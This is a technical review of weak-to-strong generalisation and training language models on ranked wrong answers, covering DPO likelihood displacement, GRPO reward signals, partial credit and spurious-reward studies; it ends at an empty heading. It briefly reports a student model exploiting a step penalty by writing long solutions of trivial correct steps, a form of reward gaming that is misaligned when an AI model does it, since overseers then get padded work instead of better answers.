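A student may filter out some of its supervisor's mistakes on its own. In 2023, Burns and colleagues made this a standard experiment, called weak-to-strong generalisation. A small model learns a task from correct labels, then labels new examples to train a larger model. The researchers compare the larger model with its weak supervisor and with a copy of itself trained on correct labels. The larger model often outperforms its supervisor. Several studies from 2026 examine when this happens with preference labels.

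Afzali and colleagues tried giving more weight to labels the supervisor is confident in. Their supervisors had only 125 million and 500 million parameters. After training on 30% of a set of human preferences, these supervisors agreed with the human labels on 63% to 69% of the remaining pairs. They then labelled those pairs for students with up to 14 billion parameters. If the supervisor gives the chosen answer a probability $q$ of being better, the pair gets the weight $2q-1$. A pair at 0.55 counts for 0.1 and a pair at 0.95 for 0.9. If the supervisor's probabilities are accurate, the chance of a wrong label is $\varepsilon = 1-q$, so the weight equals $1-2\varepsilon$, the same factor by which randomly flipping labels at rate $\varepsilon$ shrinks a preference.

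In seven of eight comparisons, students trained this way scored higher than students trained on all the human labels. A student's score is how often a separate reward model prefers its answers after preference training to its answers before. These scores are weak evidence that the labels were better than human ones. Each student had first learned to imitate the answers that its own labels marked as chosen, so the students started from different points. The measure also seems insensitive to label quality. A supervisor trained by an older method agreed with people on only 52.6% of pairs in one dataset, yet the student that learned from such labels scored 81.4%, compared with 78.8% for the student that learned from human labels. The researchers ran each experiment once. The preferences concern helpfulness, harmlessness and summary quality, where often neither answer is wrong.

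A student might also learn the quirks of one dataset instead of what makes an answer better. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (Le, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested this with reward models. Supervisors with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters labelled pairs from one dataset, and students with 8 billion parameters learned from the labels. The researchers then tested both on other datasets about the same quality, such as helpfulness. In the main results, students trained in the plain way beat their supervisors in 22 of 24 transfers to a new dataset, by up to 5.8 percentage points, although the paper stresses how fragile the students were.

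Students scored on average 1.0 point below a model trained on correct labels when tested on the original dataset, and 6.4 points below when tested on a different one. The researchers estimate that weak labels account for only 1.15 points of the 6.4-point gap, and that most of the gap comes from the change of dataset and would remain with perfect labels. They narrowed it to 5.5 points by penalising large changes in the student's internal representations from their state before training.

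Li and Cai show why choosing the supervisor with the highest ranking accuracy can be a mistake. They split a supervisor's error into a part that the student can learn and a part that it cannot. Suppose the truth is a straight line and the student can fit only straight lines. One supervisor's labels zigzag around the truth with a mean squared error of 9, of which the student can reproduce only 1. Another supervisor's labels lie on a slightly tilted line with a mean squared error of 4, all of which the student can reproduce. The second supervisor is more accurate, but its student ends up with an error of 4, compared with 1 for the first supervisor's student.

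The proofs cover squared error and students whose output depends linearly on the labels, and the experiments use synthetic data, so the results can't give exact predictions about preference training. But the reasoning fits the difference between random flips and consistent bias. A large model can easily learn to favour long answers, so a supervisor that consistently prefers them may be worse than one that makes more mistakes at random.

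Li and Cai add a few correct labels because unlabelled data cannot show which errors a student will inherit. With $m$ supervisors and $n$ correct labels, the expected loss from weighting the supervisors badly is at most proportional to $(m-1)/n$, however large the student is. A developer choosing among five supervisors might need relatively few correct labels. For questions that nobody can answer, those labels would have to come from easier questions, and the developer would have to assume that the supervisors make the same kinds of mistakes on both.

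## What a preference between two wrong answers does to a model

Training a model to prefer one wrong answer over another changes the probability of the right answer, even though the right answer never appears in the comparison. Whether that probability rises or falls depends on how often the model already makes each mistake and on what each mistake shares with the right answer.

### One update, when answers share nothing

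A language model computes a score $s$ for each possible output and turns the scores into probabilities. Treating whole answers as single outputs, we have

$$p(y) = \frac{e^{s_y}}{\sum_z e^{s_z}}$$

The denominator cancels in the DPO loss, so the loss depends only on the scores of the chosen and rejected answers. If each answer's score can change independently, a training step raises the less wrong answer's score by a small amount η and lowers the more wrong answer's score by the same amount.

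The correct answer's score stays where it was, but the sum in the denominator changes:

$$\Delta \log p_{\text{correct}} = -\log\big(1 + p_{\text{less}}(e^{\eta}-1) + p_{\text{more}}(e^{-\eta}-1)\big) \approx -\eta\,(p_{\text{less}} - p_{\text{more}})$$

Suppose η is 0.2 and the correct answer has a probability of 10%. If the less wrong answer has a probability of 50% and the more wrong one 20%, the correct answer's probability falls to 9.3%. If the two wrong answers swap probabilities, it rises to 10.5% instead.

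In this simple case, the correct answer becomes more likely whenever training lowers the probability of the more likely mistake, whether or not the ranking is accurate. The supervisor ranked the first pair accurately and so made the correct answer less likely, when the reverse ranking would have raised its probability.

### One update, when answers share features

Real models do not have a separate score for each answer. The same parameters produce all of them, so a change that favours one answer also favours answers like it. We can represent this by describing each answer with a list of features $\phi(y)$ and letting its score be the dot product of those features with the model's adjustable weights. A training step then changes the weights by $\eta(\phi_{\text{less}} - \phi_{\text{more}})$, and every answer's score changes by the dot product of that with its own features. Subtracting the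 average change gives

$$\Delta \log p_{\text{correct}} \approx \eta\,(\phi_{\text{correct}} - \phi_{\text{mean}})\cdot(\phi_{\text{less}} - \phi_{\text{more}})$$

where $\phi_{\text{mean}}$ is the average of all answers' features, weighted by probability. If each answer has one feature that no other answer has, this reduces to the earlier formula.

One wrong answer to the question about cells that double every hour miscopies the starting number but doubles correctly, and another cubes the number of hours. Suppose their probabilities are 50% and 20%, the correct answer has 10%, and other answers that don't use doubling have the remaining 20%. Suppose also that the only feature, $\phi$, is 1 for answers that use doubling (the correct one and the miscopied one) and 0 for the rest, so its average is 0.6. Preferring the miscopied answer to the cubed one changes the correct answer's log-probability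 by 0.2 × (1 − 0.6) × (1 − 0) = 0.08, which raises its probability from 10% to 10.8%. With free scores, the same preference lowered it to 9.3%. The miscopied answer gains in the same proportion, to 53.9%, because the preference favours all answers that use doubling, whether or not they copy the starting number correctly.

Now suppose the only feature is hedging. The miscopied answer reads "roughly 1,024,000, though I may be wrong", and the others state their number flatly. The average of $\phi$ is 0.5, and the correct answer's log-probability changes by 0.2 × (0 − 0.5) × (1 − 0) = −0.1. Its probability falls to 9.0%, and the cubed answer's probability falls by the same proportion. If both features count, the two effects nearly cancel and the correct answer becomes slightly less likely.

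A large set of pairs can separate the method from the hedging, though a single pair can't. If rejected answers hedge as often as chosen ones, the hedging terms roughly cancel over the whole set while the method terms add up. Developers therefore mainly have to worry about features that correlate with being less wrong across the data but that correct answers lack.

### Moving along the ability scale

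Bock's nominal response model has the same form as this one, with ability θ as an adjustable weight and category slopes as features. If θ were the only thing that training could change, the formula would become

$$\Delta \log p_{\text{correct}} \approx \eta\,(a_{\text{correct}} - \bar a)(a_{\text{less}} - a_{\text{more}})$$

Bock's model predicts this for a student whose ability rises by $\eta(a_{\text{less}} - a_{\text{more}})$. If training could change only the constants $c_k$, then, as with free scores, probability would move between kinds of error and ability would stay the same.

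The difference is large for the question $\sqrt{9.0/0.3-5}$. At θ = 0, the right answer had a probability of 5.4%, and the wrong answers 25 and 30 had about 40% each. A step with η = 0.2 on the preference for 25 over 30 raises the right answer's probability to 7.4% if it acts on ability, but lowers it to 5.3% if it acts only on the scores of the two mistakes.

A gain in ability would also show up on other questions, whereas a change to the constants affects only this one. An experimenter can therefore look for a gain by testing the student on questions outside the training data. But category slopes describe how examinees of different ability differ, and it is a further assumption that training one model on ranked errors will change it in the same way.

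### When the chosen answer becomes less likely too

DPO's loss falls when the chosen answer becomes more likely relative to the rejected one, even if both become less likely. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the chosen answer's probability. They trained small models on a single question with one-word answers. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 on average, and "Yes" was among the words whose probability rose most.

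Their explanation is close to the feature formula. A word's score rises to the extent that its output-layer vector points in the same direction as the chosen word's vector minus the rejected word's. Suppose, as a simplification, that the model places words on a scale of negation, with "Never" at 2, "No" at 1 and "Yes" at −1. Preferring "No" to "Never" is a step of −1 along this scale. The scores change by −2η for "Never", −η for "No" and +η for "Yes", so the gap between "No" and "Never" widens while "Yes" overtakes both.

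If the chosen answer is right, displacement is a defect. If it is wrong, the student should eventually abandon it, so what matters is which answers gain the probability it loses. For example, training a student to prefer a route of length 8 to one of length 11 pushes it towards shorter routes, and a route of length 5 gains more probability than the route of length 8 does. The same mechanism that leads a model trained to prefer "No" to "Never" to answer "Yes" could therefore carry a student past its training data. This is useful only if moving further in the direction from the worse mistake to the better one leads towards the truth.

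Razin and colleagues also ran an experiment that resembles training on wrong-over-wrong pairs, since most of its pairs contained two answers of the same type. They tried to make two models refuse unsafe requests more often. The models already refused most such requests, so in over 70% of the pairs both answers were refusals. After DPO, the refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the training requests fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and that of Gemma-2B-IT from 80.5% to 54.8%. Refusal rates also dropped when the researchers trained only on pairs of two refusals, and when they trained only on pairs with no refusals.

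The similarity between a model's representations of two answers helped predict which pairs would lower the chosen answer's probability. The measure adds up the internal vectors that the model computes along each answer, takes the dot product of the two sums, and subtracts the squared length of the chosen answer's sum. A higher score means the representations are more similar. In groups of 512 pairs from a general dataset, higher scores went with larger falls in the chosen answers' probability, while the number of edits separating the two texts was not a useful predictor. Training on only the 5% of refusal pairs with the lowest scores, after adjusting for length, raised refusal rates instead of lowering them. Keeping up to 15% also worked, but beyond that the rates fell again. A developer who has only wrong-over-wrong pairs could use the same filter to find mistakes that differ in more than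 detail, but it would discard most of the data.

*DPO-Shift* (2025) finds displacement on test data as well as on the training examples. But DPO routinely makes models better at following instructions, so Razin and colleagues infer that displacement is often harmless for that task.

If the chosen and rejected answers are long, they soon diverge, and from then on training lowers the probability of the rejected answer's tokens in a context that the chosen answer never reaches. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) proves, in a simplified model, that most of the lost probability then goes to the other output that was already most likely, and calls this the squeezing effect. It follows from the formula for $p(y)$, because lowering the log-probability of one token raises each other token's score in proportion to its own probability. Suppose the rejected token has a probability of 35%, another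 wrong token 60% and the correct one 5%. After a large step (η = 1), the other wrong token rises to 82% and the correct one falls to 4%. When a question is too hard for the student, the most likely alternative is usually also wrong.

*Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that handle images and text, attributes the squeezing to "easy negatives", rejected answers that the model can already tell apart from the chosen ones. Ranking a plausible mistake above an absurd one could therefore be a poor use of a training pair. However, *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) separates the two halves of the DPO update and suggests that lowering rejected answers can also be useful, and may help explain why DPO generalises better than imitation.

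Displacement can also happen because the student already favours an answer too strongly. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) shows that a DPO step makes an answer more likely if it wins more of its comparisons than the student's current probabilities imply, and less likely if it wins fewer. A route of 8 that beats 11 but loses to 7 might win 60% of its comparisons. If the student's probabilities imply 75%, training makes the route of 8 less likely, even though it wins more often than it loses.

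### The pull of a mediocre answer

In reinforcement learning, the student learns from answers that it samples itself, so common answers have more influence. If answers share no features, the score of answer $y$ grows at the rate

$$\frac{ds_y}{dt} = p(y)\,\big(r(y) - \bar r\big)$$

where $r(y)$ is the answer's reward and $\bar r$ is the student's average reward. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and all others −1, and that the student gives them probabilities of 5%, 50% and 45%. The average reward is zero. The correct answer's score grows at 0.05 × 1 = 0.05, and the mediocre answer's at 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, eight times as fast. As the mediocre answer takes over, the average reward approaches 0.8. The correct answer is still better than average, but the student now samples it so rarely that its score hardly moves.

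Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, prove that this stall can last arbitrarily long if the correct answer starts out rare enough. They compare training on the true reward with training on a false one that rates the mediocre answer as low as the worst. The time to get close to the best possible result is at least proportional to $p_*^{-14/13}$ with the true reward and at most proportional to $p_*^{-1}$ with the false one, where $p_*$ is the correct answer's starting probability. The false reward can therefore train the student faster.

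The theorem covers only a single question, with exact gradients and answers that share no features. It also requires the mediocre answer to start with more than 88% of the probability, although in the researchers' simulations training stalls when that answer starts with as little as 50%. The difference in training time has no upper limit, but the guaranteed ratio grows slowly. Making the correct answer a million times rarer raises the ratio only about threefold.

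The result can reverse when the mediocre and correct answers share features. Shang and colleagues prove that if the two answers have opposed features, the stall gets longer, and from some starting points the student never escapes it. If their features are similar enough, the mediocre answer no longer holds the student back, because whatever raises it also raises the correct one. When the similarity is very high, rating the mediocre answer low can prevent the student from ever reaching the correct answer. The miscopied cell count probably helps the student, while a well-phrased answer with a bad method probably hinders it.

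Experiments on Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, compared two rewards for requests that carried two extra constraints, such as starting the response with a verb. One gave half a point for each constraint met, and the other gave a point only for meeting both. When the model began much better at one constraint than the other, half points could lead it to learn only the easier one, while the all-or-nothing reward let it learn both. When it began about equally good at both, either reward tended to work. In some exceptions, half points quickly taught both constraints and the all-or-nothing reward failed.

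The same study gives another reason not to rely on ranking accuracy when choosing a judge. The researchers trained four language models with 13 reward models and checked whether the more accurate reward models produced better students. They then tried a version of ranking accuracy that doesn't penalize a misranking if the inferior answers still score below the student's average, since training makes such answers less likely anyway. This version usually predicted the students' improvement better than plain ranking accuracy did, but the correlation stayed below 0.4.

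### When every attempt is wrong

The all-or-nothing reward works only if the student sometimes succeeds. The standard way to train models on checkable problems, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), samples a group of answers to each question and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. If every answer is wrong, every reward equals the average, so the student learns nothing from that question.

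*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that with right-or-wrong rewards, the size of the update is proportional to the standard deviation of the rewards in the group, which is $\sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$ for $k$ right answers out of $G$. In a group of eight, the standard deviation is 0.5 with four right answers, 0.33 with one and 0 with none. A student that succeeds 1% of the time will get all eight answers wrong in 92% of groups.

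Groups without any signal are common. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) reports that 69% of logged groups contained only right answers or only wrong ones when a 9-billion-parameter model trained on school mathematics with four answers per group. In *From Absolute to Relative* (Niu, He and colleagues, 2026), the share of groups with mixed results fell below 40% in the later stages of training.

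Graded rewards restore the signal because some wrong answers then score above the group's average. *Stepwise Guided Policy Optimization* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) grades a wrong answer by the share of its steps that come before the first error. A five-step solution that first goes wrong at the fourth step scores 3/5, and a function converts this score into a reward lower than that of a correct answer.

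Chen and colleagues analyse a two-step problem in which the student gets the first step right with probability $p$ and then the second with probability $q$. Under right-or-wrong rewards, the push towards the right first step is proportional to $p(1-p)q$. If a correct first step earns half a point, the push is proportional to $p(1-p)$, so when $q$ is 1%, the student learns the first step a hundred times as fast. Partial credit weakens the push on the second step by a factor of $p$, but they prove that if both probabilities start at one half, the student with partial credit is ahead after every update. This is consistent with the stall theorem because the partly correct answer shares its first step with the correct one, which is the case in which a mediocre answer helps.

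Their experiments used graded rewards only for groups in which every answer was wrong, and only in the first three of twelve passes through the training questions. The table gives average scores on nine mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | Before training | GRPO | With graded wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 62.85 | 63.72 | 64.91–66.19, depending on the judge |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 51.58 | 53.06 | 53.81 |
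| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 39.85 | 40.11 | 41.00 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 43.74 | 44.39 | 45.06 |
| QwQ-32B | 78.84 | 79.15 | 80.17 |

The gains over GRPO are between 0.7 and 2.5 points, and scores on some individual benchmarks fell. The judge that looked for the first error also had a reference solution. These results therefore support the claim that a model can learn from graded errors, but not that a supervisor without the answer could do the grading.

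In a separate experiment, Chen and colleagues trained only on groups in which every answer was wrong. Averaged over four benchmarks, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct improved by about 1.1 points and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct by about 2.1. Training only on correct answers gave slightly smaller gains. On the training questions, however, correct answers raised both models' scores by about 7 points, while graded wrong answers raised the larger model's score by about 2 and lowered the smaller model's. We would expect this pattern if the wrong answers improved general ability without teaching the solutions to particular questions, though differences this small could also be noise.

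### Rewarding a failure for being less bad

GRPO usually subtracts the group's mean reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation, which removes the scale of the rewards. If seven wrong answers score 0.1 and an eighth scores 0.2, the eighth gets an advantage of 2.65, the same as a single correct answer would get among seven failures. Training therefore reinforces the least bad wrong answer as strongly as it would a correct one.

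Garg, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *CoRPO*, object to this. In one of their examples, GRPO reinforces a failed answer with a reward of −1 because its group averages −1.125. In a typical batch from early in training, 18% of all answers were failures that GRPO reinforced. They propose comparing each answer with either the group's average or a fixed threshold for correctness, whichever is higher. This discourages every wrong answer, but discourages less wrong ones less strongly.

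They trained an 8-billion-parameter model to judge pairs of solutions. Adding the threshold lowered the score of a judge trained on code from 67.1% to 65.5% on code, but raised it from 60.2% to 61.7% on mathematics. A judge trained on mathematics lost 1.5 points on mathematics and gained only 0.2 on code. The evidence that reinforcing failures does harm is therefore weak. The threshold is still attractive for pairs of wrong answers, because it uses their ranking without reinforcing any of them. A developer who knows that every answer is wrong can set the threshold above them all.

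Credit for good steps can also distract the student from the final answer. In *CAPO*, Xie, Shi and colleagues (2025) had a language model mark the wrong steps in each solution and penalised those steps. When the penalty was too large, the student wrote longer solutions full of simple, correct steps, and its final answers got worse. They recommend always giving the final answer more weight than the steps. They also found that credit for steps can slow learning early in training and is most useful late, whereas Chen and colleagues saw the largest benefit early and in the middle. The methods differed, though, because Xie and colleagues penalised wrong steps in all solutions and Chen and colleagues graded only groups that had failed completely. For students that almost never succeed at first, Shang and colleagues cite the compromise of rewarding partial success until some answers are fully correct,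 then rewarding only those.

Niu and colleagues rank all the answers in a group and add a small bonus for rank to the right-or-wrong reward, so wrong answers receive different rewards but the bonus does not override correctness. They report gains over GRPO in mathematics and logic. Rewards based on rank alone did slightly worse.

A model can also learn from a failed group without ranking the mistakes. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* proposes giving every right answer +1 and every wrong answer −1, regardless of the other answers in the group. When all the answers are wrong, training then makes each of them less likely, which on average raises the chance that a group will contain at least one right answer. *Balancing Reference Guidance and Free Generation in Trajectory Rollouts for Reasoning RL* (2026) instead adds a correct solution to the failed group, which requires a reference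 answer.

*Leveraging Error Diversity in Group Rollouts for Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) penalises a mistake more heavily the more often it appears in the group. This may work because, under the free-score formula, the correct answer gains most when training pushes down the most popular mistake. The method raised Qwen3-8B's average score on seven mathematics benchmarks from 47.82 to 54.11 when added to DAPO, a variant of GRPO, and from 36.75 to 38.35 when added to plain GRPO. DAPO discards groups in which every answer is wrong, so the larger gain came from questions that the student sometimes got right.

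These alternatives require knowing only that an answer is wrong, not how wrong it is. Chen and colleagues compared their graded rewards mainly with GRPO, which provides no training signal when every answer in a group is wrong. Some of their gains could therefore come from having any signal at all on the hardest questions, rather than from ranking the mistakes correctly. A fairer test would compare graded rewards with an equal penalty for every mistake, or with the same grades randomly shuffled among the mistakes.

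## Experiments that train on graded wrong answers

Yao and colleagues showed with a small model on four tasks that a student trained only on pairs of wrong answers can learn to give more right ones. But rankings with many mistakes worked about as well as perfect ones, and other researchers have since produced gains from pairs in the wrong order and from random rewards. A gain alone therefore doesn't show that the student learned from the ranking.

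### Llama3-8B on four tasks

The student was Llama3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters. For each task, Yao and colleagues used DPO to train it separately on eight sets of 4,000 wrong-over-wrong pairs. The student wrote all the answers in four sets, and the other four also included answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. In each group of four, GPT-4o ranked the pairs in three sets, using a different method for each, and the wrongness proxy supplied perfect rankings for the fourth.

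The table shows the share of right answers to questions that were not in the training data. A biography counts as right if Wikipedia passages support more than 90% of its facts.

| Task | Before training | Average of eight sets | Best of eight sets | The two sets with perfect rankings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 2.7% | 8.0% | 12.9% | 10.8%, 8.6% |
| Shortest route | 14.2% | 22.5% | 30.3% | 18.2%, 22.6% |
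| Puzzle with three blanks (Knowledge Crosswords) | 55.5% | 58.7% | 62.7% | 57.6%, 58.1% |
| Commonsense questions | 66.9% | 68.3% | 69.8% | 68.9%, 69.7% |

Accuracy rose by 4.5 percentage points on average, and by 7.0 points with the best set. The remaining wrong answers were less wrong by an average of 0.074 on the proxies' 0-to-1 scale. The average gap between the student's confidence and its accuracy also shrank by 4.4 points.

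The best results overstate the effect because the researchers used the same test questions to choose the best of eight students and to measure its gain, which favors lucky scores. They also used a single random seed throughout. The test sets were small, with about 62 questions for three of the tasks and 38 for routes. The best gain on commonsense questions amounts to fewer than two extra correct answers, and the best gain on routes to about six. Still, all eight training sets raised accuracy on biographies, routes and the puzzle, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole effect.

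Some of the results are less impressive than they sound. A student can raise its biography score just by leaving out doubtful facts. In a puzzle that the paper presents as a success, the trained student picks the right option but contradicts its own reasoning. It writes that Damon Wayans did not act in *Earth Girls Are Easy*, then picks an option that requires that he did.

Pairs that ranked a right answer over a wrong one usually worked better than wrong-over-wrong pairs. On the three tasks other than biographies, right-over-wrong pairs raised accuracy by as much as 13.4 points on average, compared with 6.4 for the best set of wrong-over-wrong pairs. On the puzzle, they took the student to 80.5%. But on routes, when the student had written the answers itself, right-over-wrong pairs reached only 15.3%, compared with up to 29.2% for wrong-over-wrong pairs. The student rarely found a shortest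 route, so its right answers may have come mostly from the easier maps.

### Little transfer to other tasks

Yao and colleagues also tested the students on two related tasks outside their training. Students trained on commonsense questions had to choose a plausible continuation for a short text, and students trained on routes had to work out how much could flow through a network. With GPT-4o's rankings, accuracy fell by about 1.5 points on the first task and rose by about 1.8 on the second, an average gain of only 0.2 points.

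On the network task, however, the wrong answers came much closer to the truth, and the average proxy score rose from 0.11 to 0.34. The students learned to give better estimates but did not become much more likely to give the right answer. This is useful to someone who wants an approximate answer, but it is weak evidence of a general gain in ability.

The researchers then trained students on medical questions and university science problems, for which they had no wrongness proxy. Accuracy fell in seven of eight comparisons and rose by 0.3 points in the other. These tasks are closer to the method's intended use than the main four, because people would want to rank errors where nobody has a formula for measuring them. Yao and colleagues conclude that the method does not help everywhere and suggest that the judge needs better instructions for telling such errors apart.

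### How much the ranking contributed

If the student learned from the order of the answers, more accurate rankings should produce larger gains. Yao and colleagues found little such relationship. Across tasks and training sets, ranking accuracy had a correlation of 0.002 with the gain in right answers and 0.26 with the improvement in wrong answers.

Perfect rankings raised accuracy by 4.5 points on average. GPT-4o's rankings raised it by the same amount, although the three methods ordered only 62% to 71% of pairs correctly. On routes the student had written itself, perfect rankings led to 18.2% accuracy. GPT-4o's scores on the widest-margin pairs led to 29.2%, with about 65% of those pairs in the right order.

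The ranking could still matter despite this result. GPT-4o's best sets contained only pairs with a large difference in score, while the perfect rankings apparently covered small differences too. GPT-4o also read the reasoning, which the route proxy ignores. The overall correlation also hides differences between tasks, since more accurate rankings did produce larger gains on biographies.

The student may instead have learned mainly from the fact that every answer was wrong. The researchers used the answer key to remove correct answers, so the rejected answer was never right. Razin and colleagues found that DPO can lower the probability of both answers in a pair. If that happened here, training would have shifted probability from wrong answers to other outputs, including right answers, regardless of which wrong answer the judge preferred.

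An experimenter could test this by training one student on the rankings, another on the same pairs in random order, and a third on the pairs in reverse. Yao and colleagues report no such comparison in the main text or the appendix. Without one, nobody can tell how much of the 4.5 points came from the ranking.

The experiment also doesn't test whether a student can surpass its supervisor. The judge, GPT-4o, is much stronger than the student, Llama3-8B, and no student in the study learned from a judge weaker than itself. The student could already solve some of the problems, so a higher success rate might mean that it used existing skills more often.

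The researchers also used validation questions with known answers to choose the learning rate, the number of passes through the data and two other settings from a grid of 81 combinations. They warn that the results are sensitive to these choices. Four alternatives to DPO, tried on routes without such tuning, either collapsed or made the student worse. A developer without an answer key would have to choose the settings on a similar task that has one, and those settings might not carry over.

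### Training a model to prefer wrong answers to right ones

In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment closer to the missing comparison. Their student model, Nemotron-8B, was already good at mathematics. A smaller model, Nemotron-4B, wrote solutions to 3,500 problems, which the researchers used to build pairs with every combination of right and wrong answers. They then trained a separate copy of the student on each combination.

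| Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Mathematics | Science and theorem questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | No training | about 71.1% | about 56.7% |
| Right | Wrong | 73.0% | 57.26% |
| Right | Right | between 71.9% and 73.0% | 56.72% |
| Wrong | Right | between 71.9% and 73.0% | 56.63% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 71.9% | 57.09% |

All four combinations improved the student's mathematics, even the one that rewarded it for preferring wrong answers to right ones. Training on right-over-wrong pairs raised the student's score by 1.9 points. Reversing the pairs reduced that gain by at most 1.1 points, so at least 0.8 points of it did not depend on putting the right answer first.

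If a student's accuracy improves after training on pairs in the wrong order, then a gain after training on pairs in the right order isn't enough to show that the order helped. Testing that requires the difference between the two gains, which Yao and colleagues did not measure.

Lee and colleagues reply that a large part of the signal lies in the quality of the reasoning. A solution can be well reasoned and still get the final answer wrong because of a slip, so a model could learn something useful from a preference for it. They had a language model rate solutions on five qualities, such as whether each step follows from the one before. They then selected the pairs with the largest differences in these ratings from a set in which a large model had written the chosen solution and a small model the rejected one. On hard mathematics problems, a model trained on 5,000 selected pairs scored within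 0.65 points of one trained on all 16,500. Differences in the coherence of the steps were the most reliable basis for selection.

This supports the idea that reasoning quality matters, but it doesn't explain the reversed pairs well. Wrong solutions probably contain worse reasoning than right ones on average, so preferring them should have taught the student to reason worse. The paper also describes no rule for choosing which of two wrong answers to prefer. If the choice was arbitrary, the gain of 0.8 points from wrong-over-wrong pairs came without any ranking. The researchers compared the selected pairs only with the full set, so 5,000 random pairs might have done as well.

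Part of the gain could also come from how they chose the final model. They kept the best-performing saved version from late in each training run. If they judged this by the same benchmarks, picking the best of several noisy scores would produce a small apparent gain over the untrained student, whose score was not selected this way, even if training had no effect.

The science results hint at another explanation, that the student may learn mostly from the rejected answers. Scores were about 0.5 points higher when the rejected answer was wrong than when it was right, while whether the chosen answer was right changed scores by only about 0.1 points. This explanation would also fit the results of Yao and colleagues, whose rejected answers were always wrong. But the differences are small and the student had little room to improve, so the pattern might not hold for a model that fails most of its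 questions.

### Gains from random and false rewards

In reinforcement learning, even rewards with no information about correctness can improve a model. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model, with several kinds of reward. The table shows how its accuracy changed on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems.

| What earned a reward | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
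|---|---|
| The correct answer | +29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | +27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | +24.1 |
| A coin toss | +21.4 |
| Any answer in the requested format | +13.8 |

To choose the wrong answers, the researchers sampled 64 answers to each question and kept the questions whose most common answer was wrong. They then rewarded the model only for giving that wrong answer, yet it became much better at giving correct answers on the test.

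Shao and colleagues attribute this to the model's existing tendency to write out its reasoning as computer code, which it often did even though it could not run the code. On MATH-500, 60.9% of its answers with code were right, compared with 28.0% of those without. Training with false or random rewards raised the share of answers with code from 65% to over 90%. Training could therefore improve the model's answers by making it use code more often, even if the reward did not identify good answers.

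A revised version of the paper attributes the effect of random rewards to clipping, a feature of GRPO that limits how far one update can change a token's probability. Suppose the limit is a 20% increase. A token with a probability of 1% cannot rise above 1.2% in one update, while a token at 90% could never rise by 20% because its probability would exceed 100%. The limit therefore restricts rare behaviour more than common behaviour, so random rewards can strengthen whatever the model already does most.

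Others disagree about the cause. Qwen2.5-Math-7B may have already seen the test problems. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review, reports that the model could complete 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems when given the first 60% of their text, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that false rewards make Qwen models retrieve memorised answers. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) emphasises how clipping changes the variety of a model's answers. *Checking the Checkers* also cites work that finds the clipping bias too small to explain the gains and reports gains in models from other families. It concludes that the question is open.

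Prompts may also matter. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained a version of OLMo-2 on random strings of tokens with random rewards. The results differed sharply depending on whether the strings came with an instruction to solve a mathematics problem. The paper suggests that the prompt draws out useful behaviour the model can already produce, and that some random updates then reinforce it.

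The order of answers matters much more on new problems. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on calculation problems that the model could not have memorised. The model's accuracy rose steadily with correct rewards and showed at most small, unstable gains with random ones. When the researchers inverted the rewards, so that wrong answers earned more than right ones, performance quickly collapsed. Shao and colleagues found a similar pattern on a 2025 mathematics competition held after the model's training data ended. True rewards had a clear advantage, while the other rewards changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

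False and random rewards mostly failed to improve Llama and OLMo models, and sometimes made them worse. This makes Yao and colleagues' results somewhat more credible, because their student was a Llama model. The support is only indirect, since they used DPO rather than GRPO. The concern is greater for Chen and colleagues' experiments with graded rewards, because four of the five students came from the Qwen family, although the fifth, based on Llama, also improved. Shao and colleagues advise researchers to test any new reward on several families of models. Tests of ranked errors should also include questions written after the model's training and a student trained on shuffled rankings.

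### Which mistakes are worth rejecting

A student model may learn more from rejecting a convincing mistake than an obvious one. In *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal*, Di, Han and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write solutions that look sound but reach a wrong answer. They then used DPO to train three students that had already been through reinforcement learning, with these solutions as the rejected answers and the student's own correct solutions as the chosen ones. The convincing mistakes raised each student's average score across seven benchmarks, by about 2 points for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Ordinary mistakes sampled from a model did not improve all three students.

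The mistakes these students learned most from are also the ones a judge is most likely to misrank, which is a problem for wrong-over-wrong pairs. Di and colleagues built a reward model that ordered 98.9% of ordinary right-and-wrong pairs correctly, yet in one of their examples it gave a convincing wrong solution 3.34 points and the correct solution 3.21. They could still order that pair correctly because they had the answer key.

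A supervisor without an answer key can rank two wrong answers more reliably when one is much worse than the other, and the students of Yao and colleagues gained most from such pairs. But the worse answer in these pairs is often obviously bad, and the student may already avoid it. The student could learn more from a closer pair if the supervisor ranks it correctly, so the best gap depends on the supervisor as well as the student.

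### Partial credit for mathematical proofs

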